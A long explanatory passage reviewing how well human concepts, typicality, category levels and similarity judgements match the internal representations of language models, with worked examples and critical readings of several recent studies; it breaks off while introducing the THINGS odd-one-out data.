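# Human Concepts and AI Representations: How Far They Match, Why It Matters for Teamwork, and What Symbolic Grounding Can Do

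## People's concepts, models' representations and what aligning them means

Semantic alignment is agreement between people and an AI model about which things belong together, how those things relate to one another, and what their names refer to. A person who recognises both a sparrow and a penguin as birds is using a concept, a mental representation that treats different things as being of one kind. The things a concept groups together, in this case birds, form a category. A neural network trained on text or photographs also treats some inputs alike and others differently, but it does so using long lists of numbers that nobody designed and that carry no labels. Psychologists have measured human concepts since the 1970s, and much of the work on models borrows their methods and data.

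The comparison matters because people and models communicate in words. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people can't give an AI system human values until the system and its users share the concepts people use to state those values. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. The classifier labels a photograph of a wolf in snow correctly, so the output doesn't reveal that its label "wolf" refers to something English speakers don't mean by the word.

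People have concepts of individuals, properties such as length, and abstract things such as numbers, as well as concepts of categories (*Concepts*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). But the classic experiments deal mostly with categories of concrete things, which people find easy to rate.

### Graded membership and typicality

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch set out to show that everyday categories do not fit a view often traced to Aristotle, in which a short list of conditions defines each category, a thing either meets them or does not, and all members belong equally. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she asked 209 students to rate how well items fitted their idea of each of ten categories, including fruit, bird, furniture and weapon. Each category had a list of 50 to 60 items, and the scale ran from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one or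 not a member at all. The instructions gave the example that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which one a person would rather own.

The students found nothing odd in the request, and their average ratings were remarkably stable. When Rosch split the sample at random, the averages of the two halves correlated at .97 or higher in every category. Students from the west and east coasts of the United States agreed at .92 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95 percent of the students gave the best-rated item a 1. Psychologists call the quality that these ratings measure typicality, and it has effects outside the rating task: Rosch had already found that it predicts how quickly people confirm sentences of the form "a robin is a bird". (The ratings have had a second life, since Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised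 them as a test for language models.)

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that the most typical members of a category are those that share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories. On this account, a penguin is a less typical bird than a robin because it swims and cannot fly, which makes it less like most birds and somewhat more like a seal. They asked people to list attributes for items whose typicality was known, and found high correlations between typicality and shared attributes in the direction they expected.

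The bottom end of Rosch's scale does not distinguish "a poor example" from "not an example". *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) measured the two judgements separately. Thirty students decided, yes or no, whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, and did so again in a second session, while a separate group of 24 rated typicality. The students agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about bookends, and many changed their minds between sessions. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* puts such reversals at up to 22 percent for borderline items, with questions such as whether an olive is a fruit. Typicality and membership are therefore both matters of degree. A penguin is certainly a bird, though an untypical one, while it is unclear whether bookends are furniture at all.

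Typicality and degree of category membership are still closely linked. Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* reanalysed the McCloskey and Glucksberg data and found that the more typical an item is, the more likely people are to say it belongs to the category, with the probability following a threshold curve. The data departed systematically from this curve, and Hampton traced some of the departures to the typicality ratings, because people rate unfamiliar items as less typical and mere association with the category also shifts their ratings. Testing a model against typicality ratings therefore partly tests it against familiarity.

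Theories differ on how the mind stores a category. Prototype theories hold that it keeps a summary of the typical member and compares new things with that. Exemplar theories hold that people compare a new thing with remembered instances, which makes it easier to explain why their judgements shift with context. Both accounts predict graded typicality, so a model's success in reproducing typicality ratings does not show which is right.

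### Levels of a hierarchy

Categories also nest inside one another. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) uses Rosch's example that an office chair is a chair and a chair is a piece of furniture. No level has logical priority, but people favour the middle one. In the original experiments, as Tanaka and Taylor (1991) recount them, people naming a picture usually chose "table" over "furniture" or "coffee table". They were also faster to confirm that it showed a table than that it showed furniture or a coffee table.

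Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this the basic level and explained it by the way attributes come in bundles. An animal with a beak, to use an illustration from Tversky and Hemenway, tends also to have wings, fly and build nests. Some ways of cutting up the world follow these bundles better than others, and the 1976 paper offers a measure of how well. The cue validity of an attribute for a category is the probability that a thing belongs to the category, given that it has the attribute. Add up the cue validities of all the attributes that the category's members have in common, and the total says how sharply the category stands out from its neighbours. Furniture scores low because its members have little in common, so there are few terms to add. Kitchen chairs have plenty in common, but they share most of it with other chairs, so each term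 is small. Chair does well on both counts. (The restriction to common attributes is essential. Every chair is a piece of furniture, so any single attribute signals furniture at least as strongly as it signals chair, and without the restriction the widest category would always win.)

To test the idea, Rosch and colleagues had 200 students list attributes for 90 object names from nine hierarchies, with twenty students for each set of names, and kept only the attributes that at least six students had listed. Basic categories were the most general ones whose members share a significant number of attributes. In further experiments, they were also the most general categories whose members have similar shapes and call for similar body movements, and the ones that children name earliest. The basic level is not always the middle level of a biological taxonomy. The researchers had put bird at the top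 and sparrow in the middle, but Tanaka and Taylor give bird as an example of a basic-level name.

A model can thus agree with people at one level of the hierarchy and fail at another. For example, it may distinguish furniture from vehicles but confuse chairs with stools. Ilievski and colleagues note that similarity-based machine-learning methods typically omit the hierarchy entirely.

### Grouping and naming

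People who see the same similarities between objects may still name them differently. In a 1999 study, Barbara Malt and colleagues had speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentinean Spanish name sixty ordinary containers, such as bottles and jars, and separately sort them by similarity. The three groups' sortings agreed closely, but their names grouped the containers quite differently. The Chinese word *ping*, for instance, covered objects that English speakers divided between "bottle" and "jar". Similarly, English separates a seat for one person (chair) from a seat for several (sofa), while Chinese separates hard seats without upholstery (*yizi*) from soft ones.

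The name people give an object can also vary with context within one language. In an experiment by the linguist William Labov that Ilievski and colleagues describe, people might call the same cup a bowl when they imagined it holding soup and a vase when they imagined it holding flowers.

Whether two languages' names for things match is therefore weak evidence of whether their speakers group those things the same way. This matters particularly for language models, because a model trained mostly on English text has learned about containers already sorted into bottles and jars. On a larger scale, the literature review in *Centroid analysis* cites a comparison of 1,010 concepts in 41 languages by Thompson and colleagues, who found that word meanings vary between languages that are distant in geography, history and culture.

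### Differences between individuals

Speakers of the same language also differ in their concepts, and by more than they suspect. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. They recruited 1,799 people online, half to judge animals and half to judge American politicians. Each person received one target and 36 pairs of other items from the same domain, and chose which item in each pair was more similar to the target. One question, for example, was whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Every question appeared twice, and people repeated their answer 88 percent of the time, so they were not guessing.

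Marti and colleagues report that different people agree 50 percent of the time on average, with a range from 33 to 62 percent across targets. These figures are hard to interpret because 33 percent cannot be a plain rate of matching. When a question has only two answers, two members of a large group will match at least half the time on average, however the group's opinions are divided. The clustering analysis in the same paper is a better guide. It groups people with similar answers, favoring few clusters and adding another only where the data justify it. It also allows for noise by assuming that two people with the same concept will disagree about as often as one person answers a repeated question inconsistently. With up to 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 variants of the concept for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people share a variant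 was between 14 and 70 percent for animals and between 13 and 33 percent for politicians.

The participants had little idea of this. When asked how many people in a hundred would give the same answer, they tended to guess about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave.

In a second experiment with a different task, a thousand people judged whether adjectives applied to the animals or politicians. The clustering again found similar numbers, with 6 to 11 variants per animal. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that part of this split may come from differences in what people mean by "graceful". All their participants were in the United States, so a more varied sample might well show more diversity.

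Rosch's correlations of .97 are compatible with a great deal of disagreement between individuals, because they compare the averages of two groups of about a hundred students each, and averaging cancels out individual differences. The Spearman-Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to that of a single rater, implies that groups of that size would reach .97 even if the ratings of any two students correlated at only about .24. Rosch's students evidently agreed more than that on the best examples, where they were close to unanimous.

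Because people disagree, "the human organisation" of concepts that researchers score models against is an average that may not fit any one person well. The disagreement also limits how high a model can score, since no model can match everyone in a group whose members contradict one another. The best score one could expect given that disagreement is called the noise ceiling. A score of 60 percent looks poor against a ceiling of 100 percent but very good against a ceiling of 65.

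### Embeddings, layers and directions

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list of numbers and computes a new list, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Researchers call this list an embedding when they treat it as a point in space, with each number as a coordinate. The space often has thousands of dimensions, one for each number in the list. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to be near one another in this space.

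A model therefore has a different embedding for "bird" at each layer. For language models, Shani and colleagues also distinguish static embeddings, which belong to a word before any context is processed, from contextual embeddings, which the later layers compute for the word in a particular sentence. A static embedding of "bat" covers both the animal and the sports equipment, while a contextual one can separate them. The choice of layer affects the result, so a researcher who tries all the layers and reports the best will get a more flattering figure than one who fixes the layer in advance.

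Measurements of this kind require access to a model's internals, so Shani and colleagues had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Researchers can still prompt a closed model for similarity ratings, but its ratings may not match the distances between its internal representations.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them as seen from the origin:

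$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two embeddings' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the two-entry embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions. Length makes no difference, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1.

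A concept may appear in such a space as a region where its members cluster or as a direction. In some language models, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "queen", which suggests that one direction in the space stands for royalty. A researcher can look for such a direction by collecting inputs with and without a property, such as stripes, and finding the flat boundary that best separates their embeddings. The line at right angles to the boundary is the candidate direction for "striped", and a new input's position along that line gives its score. Rane and colleagues warn that finding such a direction does not guarantee that the model uses the concept as people do. A direction can separate striped from plain pictures well and still have no effect on the model's output.

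### Comparing two similarity structures

People's concepts do not come with coordinates, and one model's coordinates mean nothing in another's space, so researchers cannot compare the two organisations directly. Representational similarity analysis instead compares the relations between items. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in neuroscience in 2008 to compare brain activity with computational models. The researcher picks a set of items, collects a similarity value for every pair from each system, and correlates the two tables. The result is a measure of representational alignment, the agreement between the similarity structures of two systems. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 items give 4,950 values per system to correlate.

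An invented example with three items shows the mechanics.

| Pair | People's rating | Model's cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| lizard and dog | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| lizard and fern | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| dog and fern | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The same figures can predict answers in the odd-one-out task, which shows three items and asks which is least like the other two. The answer is the item left out of the most similar pair. For people, the closest pair is lizard and dog, so they pick the fern. The model's closest pair is lizard and fern, perhaps because both are green and appear against foliage, so it picks the dog. A real vision model has made a similar error with a lizard. Guessing would match people's choice one time in three. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.36, but three pairs are too few to make it statistically meaningful.

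Small changes to the invented figures show how the two measures differ. Suppose a second model gives 0.97, 0.91 and 0.91 for the three pairs. Unlike people, it treats everything as nearly identical, but its correlation with people's values is a perfect 1 because correlation ignores the overall level and spread. That is usually an advantage, since people's scales and a model's cosines have no common unit, but it means a high correlation cannot show whether a lizard and a fern are far apart for the model in absolute terms. Now suppose a third model gives 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1. It leaves out the fern, as people do, and so gets a perfect score on the odd-one-out task, even though it puts the lizard almost as close to the fern (0.85) as to the dog (0.9). Because of that difference from people's values, its correlation is only about 0.55. Two studies using different measures can therefore report quite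 different degrees of alignment for the same model without either being mistaken.

### Names, reference and three separate questions

Similarity structures leave out how words get their meaning, a problem the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). A classical computer program manipulates symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Its users may interpret a symbol as meaning "horse", but that meaning is, in Harnad's phrase, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad asks how such meanings could belong to the system itself and rest on something other than more meaningless symbols. He compares this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, where each string of unknown characters leads only to another, without end.

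His proposed solution was to tie a basic set of names to the ability to recognise what they refer to through the senses. People can then learn other names from descriptions, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is without having seen one. By this standard, a model that has learned from text alone still has only words defined by other words, however good its similarity structure. Rane and colleagues regard models that learn from pictures and text together as a first step towards solving this problem. But a picture can fit several meanings of a word, as in W. V. O. Quine's story, which they also cite, of a linguist who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" when a rabbit is in view. The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or an attached part of a rabbit. The classifier that associated "wolf" with snow had much the same problem.

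"Semantic alignment" thus runs together three questions, and an answer to one does not supply the others.

A researcher can test whether people and the model form the same groups by clustering the model's embeddings and comparing the clusters with human categories. This comparison does not depend on names or on differences among the members of a group.

A more demanding question is whether the structure within and between groups is the same. Structure within a group is a matter of typicality. For example, a model might put every bird into one cluster but place the penguin at its centre and the robin at its edge. Structure between groups is a matter of distances and levels, such as whether birds lie closer to reptiles than to vehicles. Representational similarity analysis and correlations with typicality ratings can test for these kinds of agreement. Structure can agree even where named groups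 do not: speakers of three languages sorted the containers in much the same way but drew the boundaries between names in different places.

Two systems can also differ in reference, that is, in what their names stand for. A system could separate red from green traffic lights without error, and have the same table of similarities as a driver, but attach the word "stop" to green. Comparing groups or similarities would not reveal the error, because both comparisons cover only how the lights relate to one another. To find it, somebody has to check the word against the light. For the wolf classifier, the corresponding check is to test it on a photograph of a wolf on grass and another of snow with no wolf. Passing such a check would not show that the structure matches. A child and an ornithologist may apply the word "bird" to exactly the same animals and still disagree about which of them are alike.

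## Models compared with human categories, typicality and feature ratings

Without recruiting participants, researchers can use category and typicality judgements that psychologists collected in the 1970s to test whether a language model forms the same groups as people and whether those groups have the same internal structure. Shani and colleagues did this with 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from three datasets: 48 items from a 1973 study by Rosch, the 552 items of her 1975 ratings, and 449 items from McCloskey and Glucksberg.

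In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Shani and colleagues compared these items with the embeddings of more than 40 language models. The largest has 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Most are recent models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which predict the next word of a text. The others include BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, and Word2Vec and GloVe, still older methods that give each word one fixed embedding based on the words that occur near it.

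### Agreement on groups

Embeddings do not come sorted into categories, so Shani and colleagues grouped them with k-means. This procedure places a chosen number of centres in the space, assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They set the number of groups to match the number of human categories and averaged the results over a hundred random starts. They compared the groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which measures how well an item's place in one grouping predicts its place in the other. Identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores 0.

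At each model's best layer, the scores were about 0.55, well above chance. The scores measure information, not the percentage of items placed in the right group. BERT-large reached about 0.60 with only 340 million parameters, as good as or better than models two hundred times its size. In English, the researchers found no systematic relation between a model's size and its agreement with people.

The scores for static embeddings are less certain. The paper's text gives their average as about 0.45, but no value in its table of static scores is above 0.29, and most of the entries for Llama and Qwen are below 0.1. The table also lists negative values for normalised mutual information, a related measure that cannot fall below zero, so the values in at least one column cannot match its heading. The paper concludes that context processing strengthens a conceptual structure already present in the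 static embeddings, but how much is already present depends on which figures are right.

BERT's success also has more than one possible explanation. BERT is an encoder, so it represents a word using the words on both sides of it, while most of the larger models are decoders and use only the words before it. Shani and colleagues compared encoders and decoders from families with similar training data and found that the encoders still did better. But BERT also differs in how it splits text into fragments called tokens. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each item's tokens. BERT needs 1.65 tokens per item on average, and most of the other families need between 2.2 and 2.35, so their embeddings are more often averages of word fragments. The researchers conclude that tokens alone cannot explain the differences in performance, because most models share more than 60 percent of their tokens.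 BERT, however, shares less than 16 percent with any other family. Still, the number of fragments can't fully explain BERT's success, since Gemma also averages 1.65 tokens per item and does not match BERT.

When the team repeated the test in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did match the human categories better. The team suggests that smaller models were trained on too little text in these languages. The items were translated with Google Translate, so the test compares foreign words with categories that American students used. The naming study with bottles and jars gives some reason to expect that even a perfect model would match these categories less well in other languages.

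### Agreement on typicality

To test structure within the groups, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item's embedding and that of its category's name. If a model organised items much as people do, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. They then used Spearman correlations to compare the order of items by similarity with their order by human typicality ratings.

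Most of the correlations were below 0.2. Using static embeddings, Llama 3.1 70B scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on the three datasets. BERT-large scored 0.38 on the 1973 items, but with only 48 items, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. It scored 0.28 and 0.25 on the two larger datasets. Noise in the human data cannot explain such low correlations, at least for the 1975 ratings, whose averages were very stable.

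Some of the best results came from simpler systems. Word2Vec scored 0.44, 0.35 and 0.44, ahead of every next-word predictor in the comparison. The text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, scored about 0.53 on the 1973 items and about 0.3 on the others. A simple method can therefore recover, from text alone, some of what the large models' static embeddings lack.

The method may understate how well the models agree with people. The paper's cut-offs for statistical significance fit samples of all 48, 552 or 449 items, which suggests that the researchers pooled the categories in each dataset. If so, a model could rank the birds exactly as people do, and do the same for the weapons, and still get a modest score. That would happen if its words for weapons all lay closer to "weapon" than its words for birds did to "bird".

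The captions of the typicality tables raise a further doubt. According to them, a high human score means an item is untypical and a high similarity means it is central, so agreement with people would produce negative correlations. Shani and colleagues treat positive correlations as agreement, so they presumably reversed one of the scales first. The captions also refer to similarity to the centre of a group, whereas the methods section refers to similarity to the category's name.

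### Compression and distortion

The paper's boldest conclusion is that models compress information aggressively, while people keep less efficient concepts because these preserve nuance. The argument rests on a trade-off from information theory. A few broad groups are cheap to encode but lump unlike things together, whereas many narrow groups preserve the differences at a higher cost. Shani and colleagues combine the two costs in one score, and a lower score is better:

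$$\mathcal{L} = \text{complexity} + \beta \times \text{distortion}$$

The number β sets how much distortion counts, and they set it to 1.

Complexity is the amount of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. Picking out one of *n* equally likely items takes log₂ *n* bits. If someone already knows that the item belongs to a group of size *n*<sub>c</sub>, only log₂ *n*<sub>c</sub> bits remain. Complexity is the first quantity minus the average of the second over all items:

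$$\text{complexity} = \log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c$$

Identifying one of eight items takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the items form two groups of four, knowing an item's group leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the complexity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If they form groups of six and two, about 2.585 bits remain for each item in the larger group and 1 bit for each in the smaller. The average is (6 × 2.585 + 2 × 1)/8, or about 2.19 bits, which gives a complexity of about 0.81 bits. The uneven split has lower complexity because an item's group is easier to guess in advance. A single group of eight has a complexity of 0 bits, and eight groups of one have a complexity of 3 bits.

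Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding *x* and the centre of its group:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_{x \in c} \|x - \bar{x}_c\|^2$$

Shani and colleagues calculated the combined score for the human categories and for k-means groupings with different numbers of groups. The k-means groupings scored lower in most cases on all three datasets, and they concluded that models strike a statistically more efficient balance than people.

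### A comparison in the model's own space

Much of this result follows from the design of the comparison. K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between items and their centres, and that grouping also has the smallest distortion. For a given number of groups, human categories can at best equal the optimal grouping. This would be less of a problem if the human categories had a space of their own, but the psychological datasets contain ratings and no coordinates. Calculating distortion requires embeddings, so the human score must also come from a model's space. The paper doesn't specify which model.

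An invented example shows how much the choice of space matters. Suppose a model places eight animals along a line, with the robin, sparrow and thrush at 1 and the cod, tuna, trout and salmon at 5. It also places the penguin at 5, because texts about penguins mention the sea. People group the penguin with the birds, which gives two groups of four and a complexity of 1 bit. The birds' centre is at 2, so their squared distances from it are 1, 1, 1 and 9. The fish are all at the same point and add no distortion, so the average over the eight animals is 12/8 = 1.5. K-means puts the penguin with the fish, which gives groups of three and five, a complexity of about 0.95 bits and no distortion. Complexity and distortion therefore add up to 2.5 for people's grouping and about 0.95 for the model's.

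Now suppose the space reflects people's judgements and the penguin is at 1 with the other birds. People's grouping has no distortion and a total of 1, while the model's has a total of about 2.55. People's grouping is now the better one, although neither grouping has changed.

The human categories are also at a disadvantage on complexity. Rosch's ten lists from 1975 were all about the same length, which puts their complexity close to the maximum for ten groups, log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. This high complexity reflects how Rosch drew up her lists, not how people divide up the world. K-means can make groups of very different sizes, which lowers complexity.

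Setting β to 1 also treats one bit as equivalent to one unit of squared distance, a unit with no fixed meaning. Multiplying every number in a model's embeddings by ten would multiply the distortion by a hundred without changing how the concepts are organised. Shani and colleagues examined how the balance between the two terms changes with β, but this does not supply a natural value for β. They also found no significant correlation across 13 models between a model's score and its performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

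The comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that people's concepts are less efficient. It confirms that k-means groups and human categories differ, which the clustering scores had already shown. A fairer test would also score the models' groups in a space built from people's similarity judgements.

Testing single words also limits the study. Shani and colleagues chose them because participants in the original experiments also rated words without a surrounding sentence. But those participants knew which category they were rating, which resolved many ambiguities, such as the two meanings of "bat". The sentence the researchers used for contextual embeddings, "This is a bat", leaves both meanings open. Most of the items have only one or two dictionary senses, so ambiguity probably accounts for only a small part of the mismatch.

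The sample has no closed models and no open models newer than about the start of 2025. Model size had no effect in the English results, so they give no particular reason to expect a better match from larger models, but newer models differ in more than size.

### Efficiency in colour naming

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, measured the efficiency of colour naming in a space based on human perception, where the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Their measure of complexity is similar to the one above, but instead of distortion they measure accuracy, which is how much information a colour word gives a listener about the colour the speaker has in mind. The greatest possible accuracy can be calculated for any level of complexity. Earlier research that they reproduce found that the colour vocabularies of many languages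 come close to this limit.

Imel and Zaslavsky asked 39 language models to name 330 standard colours using English colour terms. The models received each colour as three numbers or, if they could process pictures, as a coloured square. Many models divided the colours more simply than English speakers do. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the English system, while Llama 3.3 did not, despite its 70 billion parameters.

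In a second experiment, a model learned made-up colour words from a few examples and then named all 330 colours. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. The words started with random meanings, but over several rounds the naming systems became more efficient and more like those of human languages, as they had when people did the same task. Only Gemini reproduced the range of complexity found in human languages, while the three other models in this experiment settled on simple systems.

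These results partly agree with those of Shani and colleagues, since many models use a simpler system than people. However, they do not suggest that nuance makes human categories inefficient. People may have an advantage here because the colour space reflects their own perception, but the calculation does not guarantee that human languages will come close to the efficiency limit, yet they do. The same may not be true of furniture and birds, and a prompted choice of colour words may not reflect a model's embeddings.

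### Sensory and motor features

Ratings of separate features can show which aspects of a concept a model captures, which typicality cannot do because it is a single number. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0. The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses and through actions with each of five body parts.

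Xu and colleagues gave the models almost the same instructions as the people. When asked how far they experienced a word by sensing or moving, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how far "human beings" experience it instead. They argue that the answers still draw on the models' internal representations, but answering the reworded question requires knowledge about people, which a model could have without organising its own concepts as people do.

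GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at .93 for pleasantness, .76 for touch and .66 for actions with the hand or arm. The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another.

| Type of feature | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less well |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 28 | 16 |
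| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on sensory and motor features. The test is fairly lenient because a model's ratings tend to resemble an average, and an average usually agrees with an individual better than another individual does. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes.

The results of representational similarity analysis were less regular than the steady decline in alignment from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features that the paper describes. For the two OpenAI models, alignment was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor features, but about 0.2 lower for motor features. For the Google models, alignment was more than 0.2 lower for both sensory and motor features, which did not differ significantly from each other.

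One explanation is that the models lack the relevant experience. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on pictures as well as text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 more for features that people rated as more closely connected with vision. This connection accounts for 70 percent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 percent for Gemini and PaLM 2. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the companies have not published enough about their training to separate the effects. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so pictures may matter less than the comparison suggests.

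The models might also have memorised some of the ratings, because both collections were public when the companies trained the models. Memorisation could inflate the scores in general, but it would not by itself explain the gap between feature types, since the sensory and motor ratings were just as available as the others.

*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) reports similarly uneven results in another language, using a different method. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict people's ratings from language representations, and its predictions were closer for visual features than for taste and smell, which people find hard to put into words. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) applies the same general approach to over 34,000 English words. A trained predictor can find information that ordinary distances between embeddings obscure, because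 it learns which directions in the embedding space matter for a given feature. Accurate predictions show that the embeddings contain this information, but not that it affects which concepts the language model treats as similar.

### Hierarchy as geometry

Neither typicality nor feature ratings test whether a model represents the levels of a hierarchy. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) examined this in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They worked with the embeddings that a model uses to choose its next word, and represented each category as a vector, an arrow with both a direction and a length. They proved that, under their definitions, the arrow for a broad category should be at right angles to the step from that category to a narrower one:

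$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

A step from "animal" to "mammal" should make mammal words more likely relative to other animal words, without changing how likely the model is to produce an animal word. The step should therefore be at right angles to "animal". For example, if "animal" is (2, 0, 0) and "mammal" is (2, 1, 0), the step is (0, 1, 0). "Bird" could then be (2, 0, 1), with the same "animal" component but a different step. Park and colleagues tested this prediction on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that lists English nouns under broader ones, and found the expected pattern in versions of Gemma and Llama 3.

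Right angles alone, however, are weak evidence of a meaningful hierarchy. Suppose any four vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, form a category, and two of them form a subcategory. If each group is represented by its average, the dot product of the two averages is 1/4, and so is the dot product of the category's average with itself. The step from the category's average to the subcategory's is therefore at right angles to the category's average, even though the grouping is arbitrary. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate method than simple averaging, so this calculation does not refute their result, but it shows why arbitrary groupings are an important control.

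WordNet is also a reference work, not a record of how people categorise things, so even a perfect match with it would not show whether a model gives the basic level special status, as people do.

### How the choice of method changes the score

All these comparisons require an assumption about which quantity in the model corresponds to which human judgement. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call this a linking hypothesis. Shani and colleagues, for instance, assume that typicality corresponds to cosine similarity with the category's name. Shah and colleagues warn that the score can also depend on the layer, on how the model splits words into tokens, and on whether the researcher represents a category by its name or by the average of its members. They make this case from earlier research and not from new measurements, but the typicality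 correlations that Shani and colleagues report illustrate it well. These are the figures for the 48 items from 1973:

| Model | Static embedding | Layer with the best clustering |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| CLIP, text half (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Phi-2 | −0.06 | 0.33 |

The layer whose clusters best match human categories may not be the one that best matches human typicality ratings. BERT appears to reflect typicality moderately well in static embeddings and Phi-2 does not, but the pattern reverses at the layers with the best clustering. Some of this difference is probably chance because there are so few items. However, on the 552 items from 1975, BERT and CLIP also do worse at the best clustering layer than in their static embeddings, and Phi-2 again does better.

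Shani and colleagues followed the model OLMo-7B through 57 stages of training and found that the layer with the best clustering shifted from layer 28 towards the middle of the network. A layer fixed in advance may therefore play a different role in another model, or at another stage of the same model's training.

Prompting a model for ratings avoids having to choose a layer, but Shah and colleagues note that answers can change with the wording and format of the question. They recommend using several linking hypotheses and comparing large models with simple statistical baselines. Without the Word2Vec scores as a baseline, for example, BERT's 0.38 would seem to result from the model's greater sophistication.

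Even a high score that held up under every method would not show that a model arrives at its ratings as people do. Shah and colleagues point out that a model can match human data well overall and still fail on the few comparisons that distinguish one theory from another. For example, people's typicality ratings reflect familiarity as well as shared attributes, so a model that captured only how often words occur could correlate with them to some extent. A model's typicality ratings for a penguin and an obscure species of finch would reveal more about its concept of a bird than a correlation over hundreds of items. The penguin is familiar but has few of the usual attributes of birds, while the finch is unfamiliar but has nearly all of them.

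## Similarity judgements by people and by models

Similarity judgements can compare any two objects, so they show more of how a person or model organises concepts than typicality ratings, which relate an item to only one category. Rating scales are an awkward way to collect these judgements because one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 3. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem because it only requires choosing one of three objects. A model can make this choice by answering the question or through the distances between its embeddings.

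### Three objects at a time

Most of this research uses *THINGS*, a database of 1,854 objects that have an English name and are easy to recognise in a photograph. It contains 26,107 photographs and groups the objects into 27 broader categories. An extension, *THINGSplus*, added typicality ratings and norms for properties such as heaviness. The compilers kept only nouns above a certain level of concreteness and dropped objects that necessarily show text. Results from the database therefore do not extend to abstract concepts such as debt or promise.

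Whether people pair two objects depends on the third object in the triplet. *VICE* (2022) includes a triplet of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone might pair the suit with the car because people make both. If a shoe replaced the flamingo, the car would be the odd one out. Researchers therefore define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people pair them, averaged over many third objects.

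The database allows about 1.06 billion triplets. A first round of online experiments produced 1.46 million choices from 5,301 people, and the total later grew to 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. The larger set covers only about 0.44 percent of the possible triplets.

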